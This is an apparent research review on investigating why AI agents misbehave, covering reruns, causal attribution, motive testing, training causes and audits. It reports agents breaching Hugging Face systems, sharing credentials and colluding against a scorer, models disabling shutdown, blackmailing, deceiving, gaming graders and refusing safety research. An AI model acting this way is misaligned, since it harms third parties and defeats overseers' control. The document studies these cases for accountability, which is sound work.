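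Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how an agent's chance of success changes during a run. They took failed attempts by a coding agent to fix real software bugs, restarted the agent at many points and recorded how often it went on to succeed. This took an average of 331 restarts for each of 47 failures. In a hypothetical run where the chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.55 at one step and to 0.10 at the next, the second step accounts for most of the loss. Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and "erosion" if the loss is more spread out. They call the step with the largest drop the "decisive step", which need not be the earliest correctable mistake.

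They then had four leading models mark the first mistake in each of the same transcripts. Only 7 of the 162 marks fell on the largest drop. The researchers tested 95 marked steps directly, and 64 showed no drop. A human annotator did somewhat better on a smaller set, but five of the ten marks tested there also showed no drop.

Some of those marks may be real mistakes, because the chance of success before a step already allows for what the agent usually does next. If an agent would misread the settings file every time, its chance of success is low before it opens the file and does not fall when it misreads it. The curve therefore finds departures from an agent's normal behaviour but not consistent bad habits. Missing such habits is a serious gap for attribution after a loss of control, because investigators would most want to find a stable disposition to cause harm. Shen and colleagues call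 a task "doomed" if the agent almost never succeeds at it, and they do not look for a decisive step in those tasks.

All of this depends on restoring the original situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states, using a fixed program in place of a model and simulating random tool failures. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, and restoring that position removed every difference. Agreement among copies therefore does not establish that they match the original. The experiment does not show how often such errors would mislead an investigator, because the final results matched in every case.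 Shen and colleagues compared their replays with the original runs and had to discard 24 of the 94 runs they tried to replay.

### The probability of necessity

Reruns can show that a factor makes harm more likely. An investigator usually wants to know something slightly different: given that the factor was present and the harm occurred, how likely is it that the harm would not have occurred without the factor? Statisticians call this the probability of necessity. Under a condition explained below, it is at least

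[P(harm | factor) − P(harm | no factor)] / P(harm | factor).

Here P(harm | factor) is the probability of harm when the factor is present. If the result is negative, the lower bound is zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the maintenance agent deletes the live database in 30% of reruns with the outdated label and in 10% with a corrected one. The bound is then (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30, or about 0.67. Out of 100 runs with the outdated label, 30 would end in deletion. With the corrected label, about 10 of the same 100 would. So at most about 10 of the 30 deletions would have happened anyway, and at least about 20 would not have happened with the corrected label.

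The condition, exogeneity, is that runs with and without the factor must not differ in other ways that affect the harm. Randomly assigning the label in faithful reruns meets this condition. Comparing past customers probably would not, because customers with outdated labels may also have older software and worse backups.

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that the lower bound becomes an exact value under monotonicity, the assumption that the factor never prevents harm that would otherwise have occurred. An outdated label could break this assumption by looking so odd that a few agents stop and check. Some of the 10 deletions expected under the correct label would then come from runs in which the outdated label had prevented a deletion. Fewer than 10 of the 30 deletions under the outdated label would have happened anyway, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. *Statistical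 inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes monotonicity as a restriction on individual outcomes. Investigators can't check it directly, because any one run happens either with the outdated label or without it.

They also have to estimate the two probabilities, which takes many reruns. With 20 reruns of each kind, they might see six deletions in one set and two in the other. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur nearly a quarter of the time even if the label had no effect.

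The result describes a class of runs. An estimate of 0.67 might interest a court that asks whether a factor more probably than not caused the harm, but the transcript of the actual run could contain evidence that it did not, for instance if the agent never opened the file containing the label.

### When many agents pursue the same end

About 700 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had removed any one of them once the attack was under way, the others would almost certainly have carried on and the harm would still have occurred. Under a "but for" test applied to each agent separately, then, none of them counts as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an outcome has more causes than it needed. The bound on the probability of necessity doesn't help either, because it falls to about zero for each agent.

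The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, that handles such cases. Roughly, an action caused an outcome if the outcome depends on it, either as things stood or after certain permitted changes to the other circumstances. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle, so the simple test does not count her throw as a cause. But Billy's stone never touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so the account counts her throw, but not Billy's, as a cause.

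The same reasoning could distinguish an agent that copied a private repository from another that was about to copy it. But investigators would need to know which agent acted first, and the July transcripts did not include times for individual actions.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extended this account to measure how much each cause mattered. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. Anything that was not a cause has a degree of zero. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five voters must switch before the result, now 6–5, depends on each remaining supporter, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote nobody has to switch, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

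The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6 and the six winners' add up to 6, so these numbers are not probabilities or shares of a total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each voter in a 1001–0 vote a degree of 1/501, so each voter's degree shrinks as the majority grows, even though the outcome is the same.

If 700 identical agents take part in a breach and any 100 would have been enough, 600 would have to drop out before the breach depended on every remaining agent. Each agent's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/601. If a single agent would have been enough, it is 1/700. Nobody knows how many agents the July attack needed, and the agents were not interchangeable, because one found the exposed credentials and posted them for the rest. That agent's degree of responsibility depends on whether another would soon have found the same credentials, and the transcripts alone are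 not enough to determine that.

Chockler and Halpern's measure also differs from methods that divide credit among joint causes. Suppose harm requires both one agent's leaked password and another agent's careless command. Correcting either action would prevent the harm, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each action's effect over every combination of the others, and gives each action half the credit. Chockler and Halpern's measure is more useful to an engineer looking for something to fix, because it shows that either correction would have worked, while the Shapley value is more useful for dividing a bill, because its shares add up to the total.

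When many agents are involved, testing what they had in common is usually more informative than testing them individually. Nearly all of the agents in the July attack ran on the same internal model, shared a message board and could reach the internet. Removing one of these might have stopped hundreds of agents at once. The outcome could therefore depend on a shared factor, which people can change, even though it depended on no single agent.

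Today's tools are far from able to run that test on a real attack. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that agents take turns, while the July agents acted simultaneously and reacted to one another's messages. A faithful replay would have to restore all of them and the services they were using, and nobody could responsibly repeat a break-in on another company's live servers. Shah excludes tools with real side effects for a similar reason. Investigators could build a simulated copy and rerun groups of agents in it, but the accuracy of the results would be limited by how closely the copy matched the original.

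The tools can do much more for a single agent in an environment that can be restored. They might establish that the maintenance agent's note at step 19 was decisive and that the database would usually have survived without it. But the reruns could look the same whether the agent made an honest mistake or knowingly wrote a false note. To tell which, investigators have to vary what the agent is told and asked to do.

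## Why the model acted as it did

What the hosting company needs to fix depends on whether the maintenance agent's false note was a mistake or a knowing breach. If the agent misread the settings file, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them will probably prevent another deletion. If the agent knew the database was live, it may find a way round the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, makes this point about an agent that deletes the code monitoring it, and calls the work of telling such cases apart "model forensics".

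The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. This definition covers a single action. Showing that a model has a lasting disposition takes more evidence, because one knowing violation may depend on the details of the situation.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

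*Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper behind the post, describes a procedure with two steps. Investigators read the chain of thought to collect possible explanations. They then test each explanation with many counterfactual reruns, comparing how often the agent misbehaves. For the maintenance agent, the list might look like this:

| Possible explanation | Change to the situation | Result if the explanation is right |
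|---|---|---|
| The agent knew the database was live and deleted it to clear the warning | Offer an equally quick way to clear the warning | Deletions fall, although the agent knows no more about the database |
| The agent took "clear whatever is causing the storage warning" as permission to delete | Tell it not to delete live data | Deletions almost stop |
| The agent thought it was in a simulation | Make the setting more convincing | Deletions fall |
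| The agent copied other agents, whose notes described similar deletions | Remove the notes | Deletions fall |

An agent that knowingly deleted the database might also obey a clearer instruction, so fewer deletions after clarifying the instruction would not prove that the agent had misunderstood the original. Investigators need a set of results that only one explanation predicts.

The researchers tried this on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions by bypassing the block instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

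The model took the shortcut less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly, as would be expected if it was avoiding effort. If it had believed that it was not supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes have said so when the researchers described the situation to it as somebody else's, but it never did.

The researchers also tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, and expected that a model with something to hide would choose a narrower review more often after taking a shortcut. They found no such pattern, but the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. The researchers are fairly confident that the model avoids effort, and much less confident that it did not see itself as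 defying the user.

This asymmetry is common. A specific prediction that comes true is good evidence, while one that fails may only mean that the experiment was poorly designed. One remedy is to try the same test on a model known to have the motive. If the choice of reviewer does not expose the motive in that model either, the test's failure to expose one in Kimi means little. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models that could serve this purpose. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit to it when asked directly.

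The post suggests a harder exercise in which two models do the same harmful thing for different reasons. In a trial version, one model sends money to a misspelt address because its prompt tells it to divert the payment. The other sends money there because the researchers changed the address everywhere in its records. A sound investigation should incriminate only the model that diverted the money knowingly.

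### Apparent resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated an experiment in which models solving maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism despite an instruction not to. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises their finding that the models, whose behaviour looked like self-preservation, were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers told the models that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared.

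A model with a strong drive for self-preservation should still interfere at least sometimes after the clarification, so the lack of interference is good evidence against such a drive in that setting. It is weaker evidence against a mild preference for staying on, since a model with that preference might also obey a direct order. The same objection applies whenever researchers stop bad behaviour by forbidding it more explicitly. Another test could leave the instruction unchanged and schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. A model that only wanted to finish its work would then have no reason to interfere, but one that wanted to stay on still would.

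Even if the benign explanation is right, the behaviour is dangerous, because an operator trying to stop an agent has the same difficulty whatever the agent's reason for resisting. The models had been told to allow the shutdown, but they overrode that instruction so they could finish some maths problems.

Models' behavior in blackmail experiments also depended on the prompt. Hopman and colleagues, whose work the post also describes, studied models that blackmail people when threatened with deletion. When they removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. The bound on the probability of necessity implies that at least 79% of the blackmail under the original prompt depended on that instruction. Something else must explain the 18% rate that remained without it.

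These are two of ten cases in which the post finds a benign explanation for alarming behaviour. The cases were chosen to show that such explanations exist, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. Calling some of them benign is also generous. In one, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview took risky actions its users would not have endorsed because it was overzealous about completing their goals, but an agent with an ordinary aim can still know that it is breaking the rules.

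Later investigators may also reinterpret a finding. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports testing Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. It found that the 4.5 models refused to help with some kinds of safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation in AI systems. Anthropic later examined similar refusals in Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model may have mistaken the requests for attempts to trick it into breaking its rules.

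UK AISI distinguishes what a model can do from its propensity, meaning whether it will actually misbehave. Investigators can generalize a propensity measured in one set of scenarios to others only if they understand what drives it. Their explanation deserves more trust if it correctly predicts how often the model will misbehave in scenarios they did not use to develop it.

### When several causes combine

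A model may have several reasons for the same action, in which case changing one feature at a time can be misleading. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment. Among the company's files, the model found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added its concerns to the email, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero.

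Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%. Removing legal concerns lowered it by only about ten percentage points, as did removing possible harm to investors. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other factors had been removed. An investigator who tested the country alone would have missed this small effect.

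Ethics also explains only part of the model's behavior. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29% when it was going to a reporter and 11% when it was going to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake mattered, since the rates would have differed less if the model had acted only on ethics.

An experiment can also mislead if the change removes only part of the factor under test or accidentally alters something else. For example, deleting the ethical passages from a legal review also makes it shorter and less alarming. *Model Incrimination* therefore looks for agreement between experiments with different weaknesses.

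### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

The model's chain of thought suggests explanations to test, but it may not reflect what produced the action. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) edited models' reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answers changed. If an answer stayed the same, the model probably had not relied on that reasoning. Reliance varied greatly between tasks, and larger, more capable models reasoned less faithfully on most of them.

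Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to report their reasoning more faithfully, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in these models even without prompts designed to provoke it. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing this research, notes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. It adds that one study which found reasoning models much more faithful than others had tested only one kind of misleading hint on one set of exam questions. A good average score therefore does not establish that a particular transcript is faithful.

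Investigators can test whether a line of reasoning influenced a model's behavior by deleting it and letting the model continue. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* cites such a result for DeepSeek R1, which had deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation. Some of its reasoning appealed to sharing an identity with an earlier model. Deleting those sentences reduced the deception rate from 46.9% to 33%, so they had some influence but did not account for most of the deception. When Macar and colleagues ran a comparable test on blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, although they look as incriminating as the sentences about shared identity.

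Questioning the model afterwards is less reliable. The same comment reports that Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number and defended this as legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it in a continuation of the same run. It never did so when the researchers asked about the act in the third person. This weakens part of the case about the library errors, where the researchers relied on the same model's third-person answers to rule out an honest misunderstanding. Its answers about someone else's conduct may differ from those it would have given about its own during the run.

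Stated reasons are also a poor guide to which causes mattered most. In the investment email study, the ethical content had the largest effect on Kimi K2.5's behaviour, but the model cited another motive more often.

Investigators still need the chain of thought. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a perfect monitor that answered yes-or-no questions about a model could not replace it, because investigators would not know what to ask. For example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results because it took the real ones for an attack, a possibility few people would have thought to ask about. If future models stop writing readable reasoning, investigators will need another source of hypotheses.

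### Agents that recognise a test

Reruns can also mislead if the agent recognises them as tests. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that only notices that a setting is artificial from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 mentioned being in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it disclosed the surveillance about as often in those runs as in the others. These results are reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

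Models differ in how much they write about being tested. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, reports that about 20% of Kimi K3's runs on the company's tests mentioned the grader, a reference solution and the construction of the test in the same run, compared with at most 2% for the Claude and GPT models. LatchBio was initially unsure whether its own tests had caused this.

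Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes worked out which bad action a test was looking for and then took it on purpose. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and prompts did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when the researchers had it play against a person. The post treats this as reassuring, since cheating that continued against a human opponent would be more worrying.

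Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Anthropic writes simulated deployments in which a failure would plausibly do harm, reads the transcripts by hand and, where it can, publishes similar scenarios beside each case. More capable models may present a different problem, because a competent model with a harmful aim would probably act where an innocent explanation was available. Investigators would then have many ambiguous incidents and no clear one.

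### What the July agents were trying to do

Without access to the model behind most of the July attack, investigators could collect explanations from the agents' reasoning but test few of them.

A misread instruction is the easiest explanation to rule out. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search 10 to 30 transcripts. They often found agents stating that their own or others' conduct was unintended, and found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

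There is also some evidence that agents knew the targets were real. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, noted that this was a "real researcher", and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack. But ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

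Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others thought they had no way to report, although they did not look for one.

Agents that knew this and carried on were misaligned in that action, by the definition in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Their aim seems to have been fairly narrow. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer or its source code, 89 in solutions or other agents' runs, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers. The classifying agents judged that about 60 of the 100 were mainly seeking information about the scorer.

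The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the sample covers only one hour. The counts also record the reasons the agents stated, which may not be the strongest causes of their actions. Still, the agents probably did not write their reasoning to mislead a reader. They tried hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

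The agents took an interest in the scorer because they misunderstood how it worked. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to compute the flags they needed. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents could have received full marks by submitting these flags. They held back because they wrongly expected the scorer to reject flags obtained this way. The breach was deliberate, but many of the agents had a mistaken reason for it. Telling them how the scorer worked might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, though it would also have let them cheat on the benchmark.

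Imitation is harder to assess. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Newcomers then saw both that the attack worked and that many other agents had joined it. An agent interested only in its score would join because the attack worked, while an imitator would join because others had. To tell these motives apart, investigators would have to show some agents only the working method and others only that many agents had joined.

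Many of the agents that ended their own runs to obtain information for the rest were running out of budget or believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag. One with a large budget left agreed to end its run after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". These agents thought they had little to lose, so although their sacrifices look like loyalty to the group, they do not show what the agents would have done with more at stake.

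### Impossible tasks, long runs and instructions

OpenAI attributes the breach to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

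This association does not show that impossibility changed the agents' aims. Agents stop when they solve their task, so those given impossible tasks run longer and have more time to find the board. Very difficult tasks might have the same effect. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be done with the specified flaw. If they are right, models have passed some of those tasks by another route.

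An impossible task alone was not enough to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if it spread the tasks evenly, several thousand of them got a task that no model had ever solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the board.

OpenAI also found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the board. If OpenAI set the allowances without regard to the task, the allowance probably caused some of the difference. A larger allowance permits a longer run, which could have given an agent more chances to find the board by accident, more time to exhaust legitimate methods, or more opportunity to persuade itself to do something it had first rejected. Investigators could distinguish these explanations by showing the board to agents at a fixed point in runs of different lengths.

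The largest reported effect comes from the agents' instructions and software. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software OpenAI uses in its products and their system prompt, a set of standing instructions that encourages the model to stay within bounds. If the reduction holds up, at least 99% of the compromises in that test depended on the sparser research setup.

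OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which change caused the reduction. Even if the instructions caused all of it, they may have clarified what the agent was allowed to do, or restrained an agent that already knew. The July transcripts suggest restraint, because agents recognised the limits without being reminded. The product setup might also have made the model behave as it does with customers, whom it may treat differently from a benchmark. A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when agents share discoveries. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, seven still might, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to start hundreds of others attacking.

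A better experiment would test all four combinations of old or new instructions with old or new software. Other versions could replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones or remove the message board. Investigators would need a simulated copy of the outside services and access to the model. OpenAI did not name the model it used in its description of the test, and it has withdrawn the internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it ran few of the agents involved, and the two models may have responded to the same circumstances for different reasons.

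## How training produced the behaviour

Better instructions may restrain a model like the one behind most of the July attack, but they don't explain why it was inclined to leave its task. To find out, investigators have to examine the tasks, scores and data used to train it before the evaluation.

### How a forbidden route earns reward

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the average. The algorithm then makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and the steps in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts. In seven, it follows the rules, fails and scores 0. In the other, it breaks into the machine that holds the answer and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the algorithm reinforces the break-in, along with the earlier decision to look for a way in, and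 discourages the steps in the seven honest attempts.

If a task can't be done within the rules, honest attempts all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Once one attempt succeeds by cheating, everything the model learns from that task favours cheating. A few broken tasks can therefore do disproportionate damage. OpenAI acknowledges that, at the scale of its training, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution.

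Its technical report gives two examples from training. One agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original and copied the original into its answer. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. Both agents received positive reward.

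It is hard to predict what a model will learn from such a reward. It might learn a trick that works on one practice website, or to take over the machine whenever its tools do not work. Both earn the same score, but only the second would matter in July.

### What OpenAI found in past training

After the breach, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, though most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding systems also increased during one of the runs that produced the internal research model.

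The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI drew the chart of serious cases on an expanded scale, so their rate may still have been low after the rise.

OpenAI believes this habit began with legitimate training. It teaches its models to work together through a collaboration tool, and they seem to have carried this over to runs where the tool was switched off. Some agents left notes in shared storage as a form of memory. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and started to reply. On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking for a file it could not reach, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes. OpenAI trained the internal research model while this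 message board existed. When agents turned the package server into a message board in July, they were probably repeating behaviour similar to what training had rewarded.

### Why a rising curve does not prove the cause

Probing can increase during training for reasons other than reward for probing. The model becomes more capable, so it finds openings that an earlier version would have missed. It may also work for longer on each task, or get tasks later in the run that are harder and more often broken. Its reasoning may become more explicit, which would make the same conduct easier to detect. Any of these could produce the curve OpenAI reports. Even if reward caused the probing in training, the July agents might have attacked Hugging Face without that reward, since they already knew a great deal about breaking into computers and many had tasks that no model had solved.

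A retraining experiment could separate these explanations. OpenAI would start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, from before the probing increased, and train three copies of it further on the same tasks. The first would receive the original scores. The second would receive no reward for successes by a forbidden route. The third would miss the same number of rewards, but for honest successes, because withholding any reward may change a model's behaviour. OpenAI would then test all three in a simulated version of the July evaluation, and repeat both the training and the test several times because training is partly random. If the second copy left its task much less often than the other two, reward for forbidden routes would be a cause. A fourth copy, trained without access to the package server, could test the effect of the message board.

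OpenAI describes no such experiment in its review. It would be expensive, and a negative result would be hard to interpret. If the second copy still misbehaved, that might be because the reviewers had missed some of the forbidden successes, which would have kept earning reward.

### Controlled training on a smaller scale

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's real training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Such a spread from narrow to broader misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because they had neither the models' weights nor the details of their training.

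The UK AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt the experiment with openly available models, as Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models on programming problems that contained three shortcuts for passing the tests without solving the problem. In one version, the prompt described the shortcuts and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the shortcuts, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about them. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in the same way but disabled the shortcuts.

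All four models learned to cheat under most settings of the first version, and two did in the second. Cheating sometimes led to serious misconduct elsewhere. In the second version, the smallest model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but in 39% when its training was repeated with a different random seed. It averaged 12.8% over all six tests, but the researchers could not clearly attribute this to cheating because the comparison copy had also drifted towards misalignment. A larger model averaged only about 6%, but this was significantly higher than its comparison copy's average.

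The comparison copies also matter because training on the invented documents raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Anyone who compared those two models only with the originals would have attributed the whole increase to reward, though the documents caused part of it.

When Golechha and colleagues added a penalty that kept a model close to its original behaviour, the model still learned to cheat, but its chain of thought described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A search that relied on written reasoning would have missed this. The problem may be smaller in OpenAI's review, because OpenAI also searched actions and outputs and found its models highly explicit about their deception.

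Experiments on checkpoints can show when a disposition grew without repeating the whole training run. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, examined several checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They made two copies of each and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader (whatever scores the model's work) preferred a certain coding style and the developer preferred its opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure was

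grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite.

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The gap rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while comparable gaps among the user, the developer and a fictional regulation stayed near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

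The researchers checked the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. In one coding test, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. This makes the o3 result fairly convincing. Running the same test on checkpoints of the internal research model might show when the July agents' preoccupation with the scorer developed, though it would not identify which tasks caused it.

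### Tracing behaviour to particular training data

Training-data attribution tries to find the individual examples behind a behaviour. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this is infeasible for any large model. *Influence functions* estimate the answer from the finished model instead. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the idea as giving one training example very slightly more weight and calculating how the model's predictions would shift. The standard formula is

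I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example and q is the behaviour under investigation, such as the text of a particular harmful action. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change if each weight increased slightly, and ∇L(q) does the same for the behaviour. The superscript T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, after H⁻¹ has adjusted the second. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, amplifies weight changes that would barely raise that loss. A negative result means that emphasising z more in training would make the behaviour more likely.

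Suppose a model has a single weight, the two gradients are 2 and 3, and the curvature is 6. The influence is −(2 × 3)/6, or −1. Removing z from a training set of a million examples would then raise the loss on the behaviour by about one millionth. Single examples usually matter very little, so a useful explanation tends to involve a large group of them.

The first obstacle is the amount of computation required. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that even the less demanding methods require storing and processing very large gradients, and it cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Checking the attributions also takes a lot of computation. The retraining used to validate them in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*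 (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly eight months on one GPU.

A high score can also mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the behaviour. The top examples for a July break-in might be ordinary programming exercises that mention the same package server. Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the one that supports the claim they want to make. A developer facing a lawsuit would have a reason to do this, and investigators could guard against it by choosing the method before they see any results.

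Reinforcement learning adds a problem that better approximations would not solve. The formula estimates the effect of a small change to a fixed set of examples, but here the model generates its own examples as it trains. Without the first successful break-in, many later ones might never have occurred, so an estimate that holds the later attempts fixed leaves out most of the first one's effect.

Comparing versions of a model can be more practical. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared the internal activity of OLMo 2, a production language model, before and after training on preference data, which marks one answer to a prompt as better than another. It traced an unwanted behaviour to contamination in that data. Because the behaviour arose in ordinary training, this result is better evidence about real faults than successfully tracing a behaviour that researchers had planted.

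*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training on responses that were appropriate in their original context could still make a model misbehave, so inspecting examples one at a time may miss the cause. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin and Ustaomeroglu, 2026) studied cases in which one model inherited another's misalignment through data that seemed benign. It also found that misalignment from narrow training spread more readily to prompts with the same kind of task than to prompts on the same subject. If reinforcement learning works similarly, investigators of the July breach should also search training exercises outside cybersecurity. On 8 May, an agent in training had tried to break out through the package server because it could not open the files for a spreadsheet task.

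### How often auditors are right

Nobody knows the true disposition of a real model, so investigators cannot easily tell how often their methods succeed. In a blind audit, researchers implant a known behaviour in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues used 56 such models to test an AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, building partly on methods from a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues. The investigator could make ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

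The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average where the behaviour came from documents and the training in concealment was weaker, but made almost no difference where the model had learned the behaviour from demonstrations. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%.

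Access to weights therefore doesn't guarantee a better audit, though a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of it. How a behaviour was trained mattered more than most of the tools. With the best tool, the investigator found over 80% of the behaviours implanted through documents, but did much worse on those learned from demonstrations. A habit that reward has strengthened over many runs probably resembles the behaviours learned from demonstrations. Even a successful audit of this kind identifies only what the model does. None of the tools gave the investigator access to the training data, so finding the source of the behaviour would have been a separate job.

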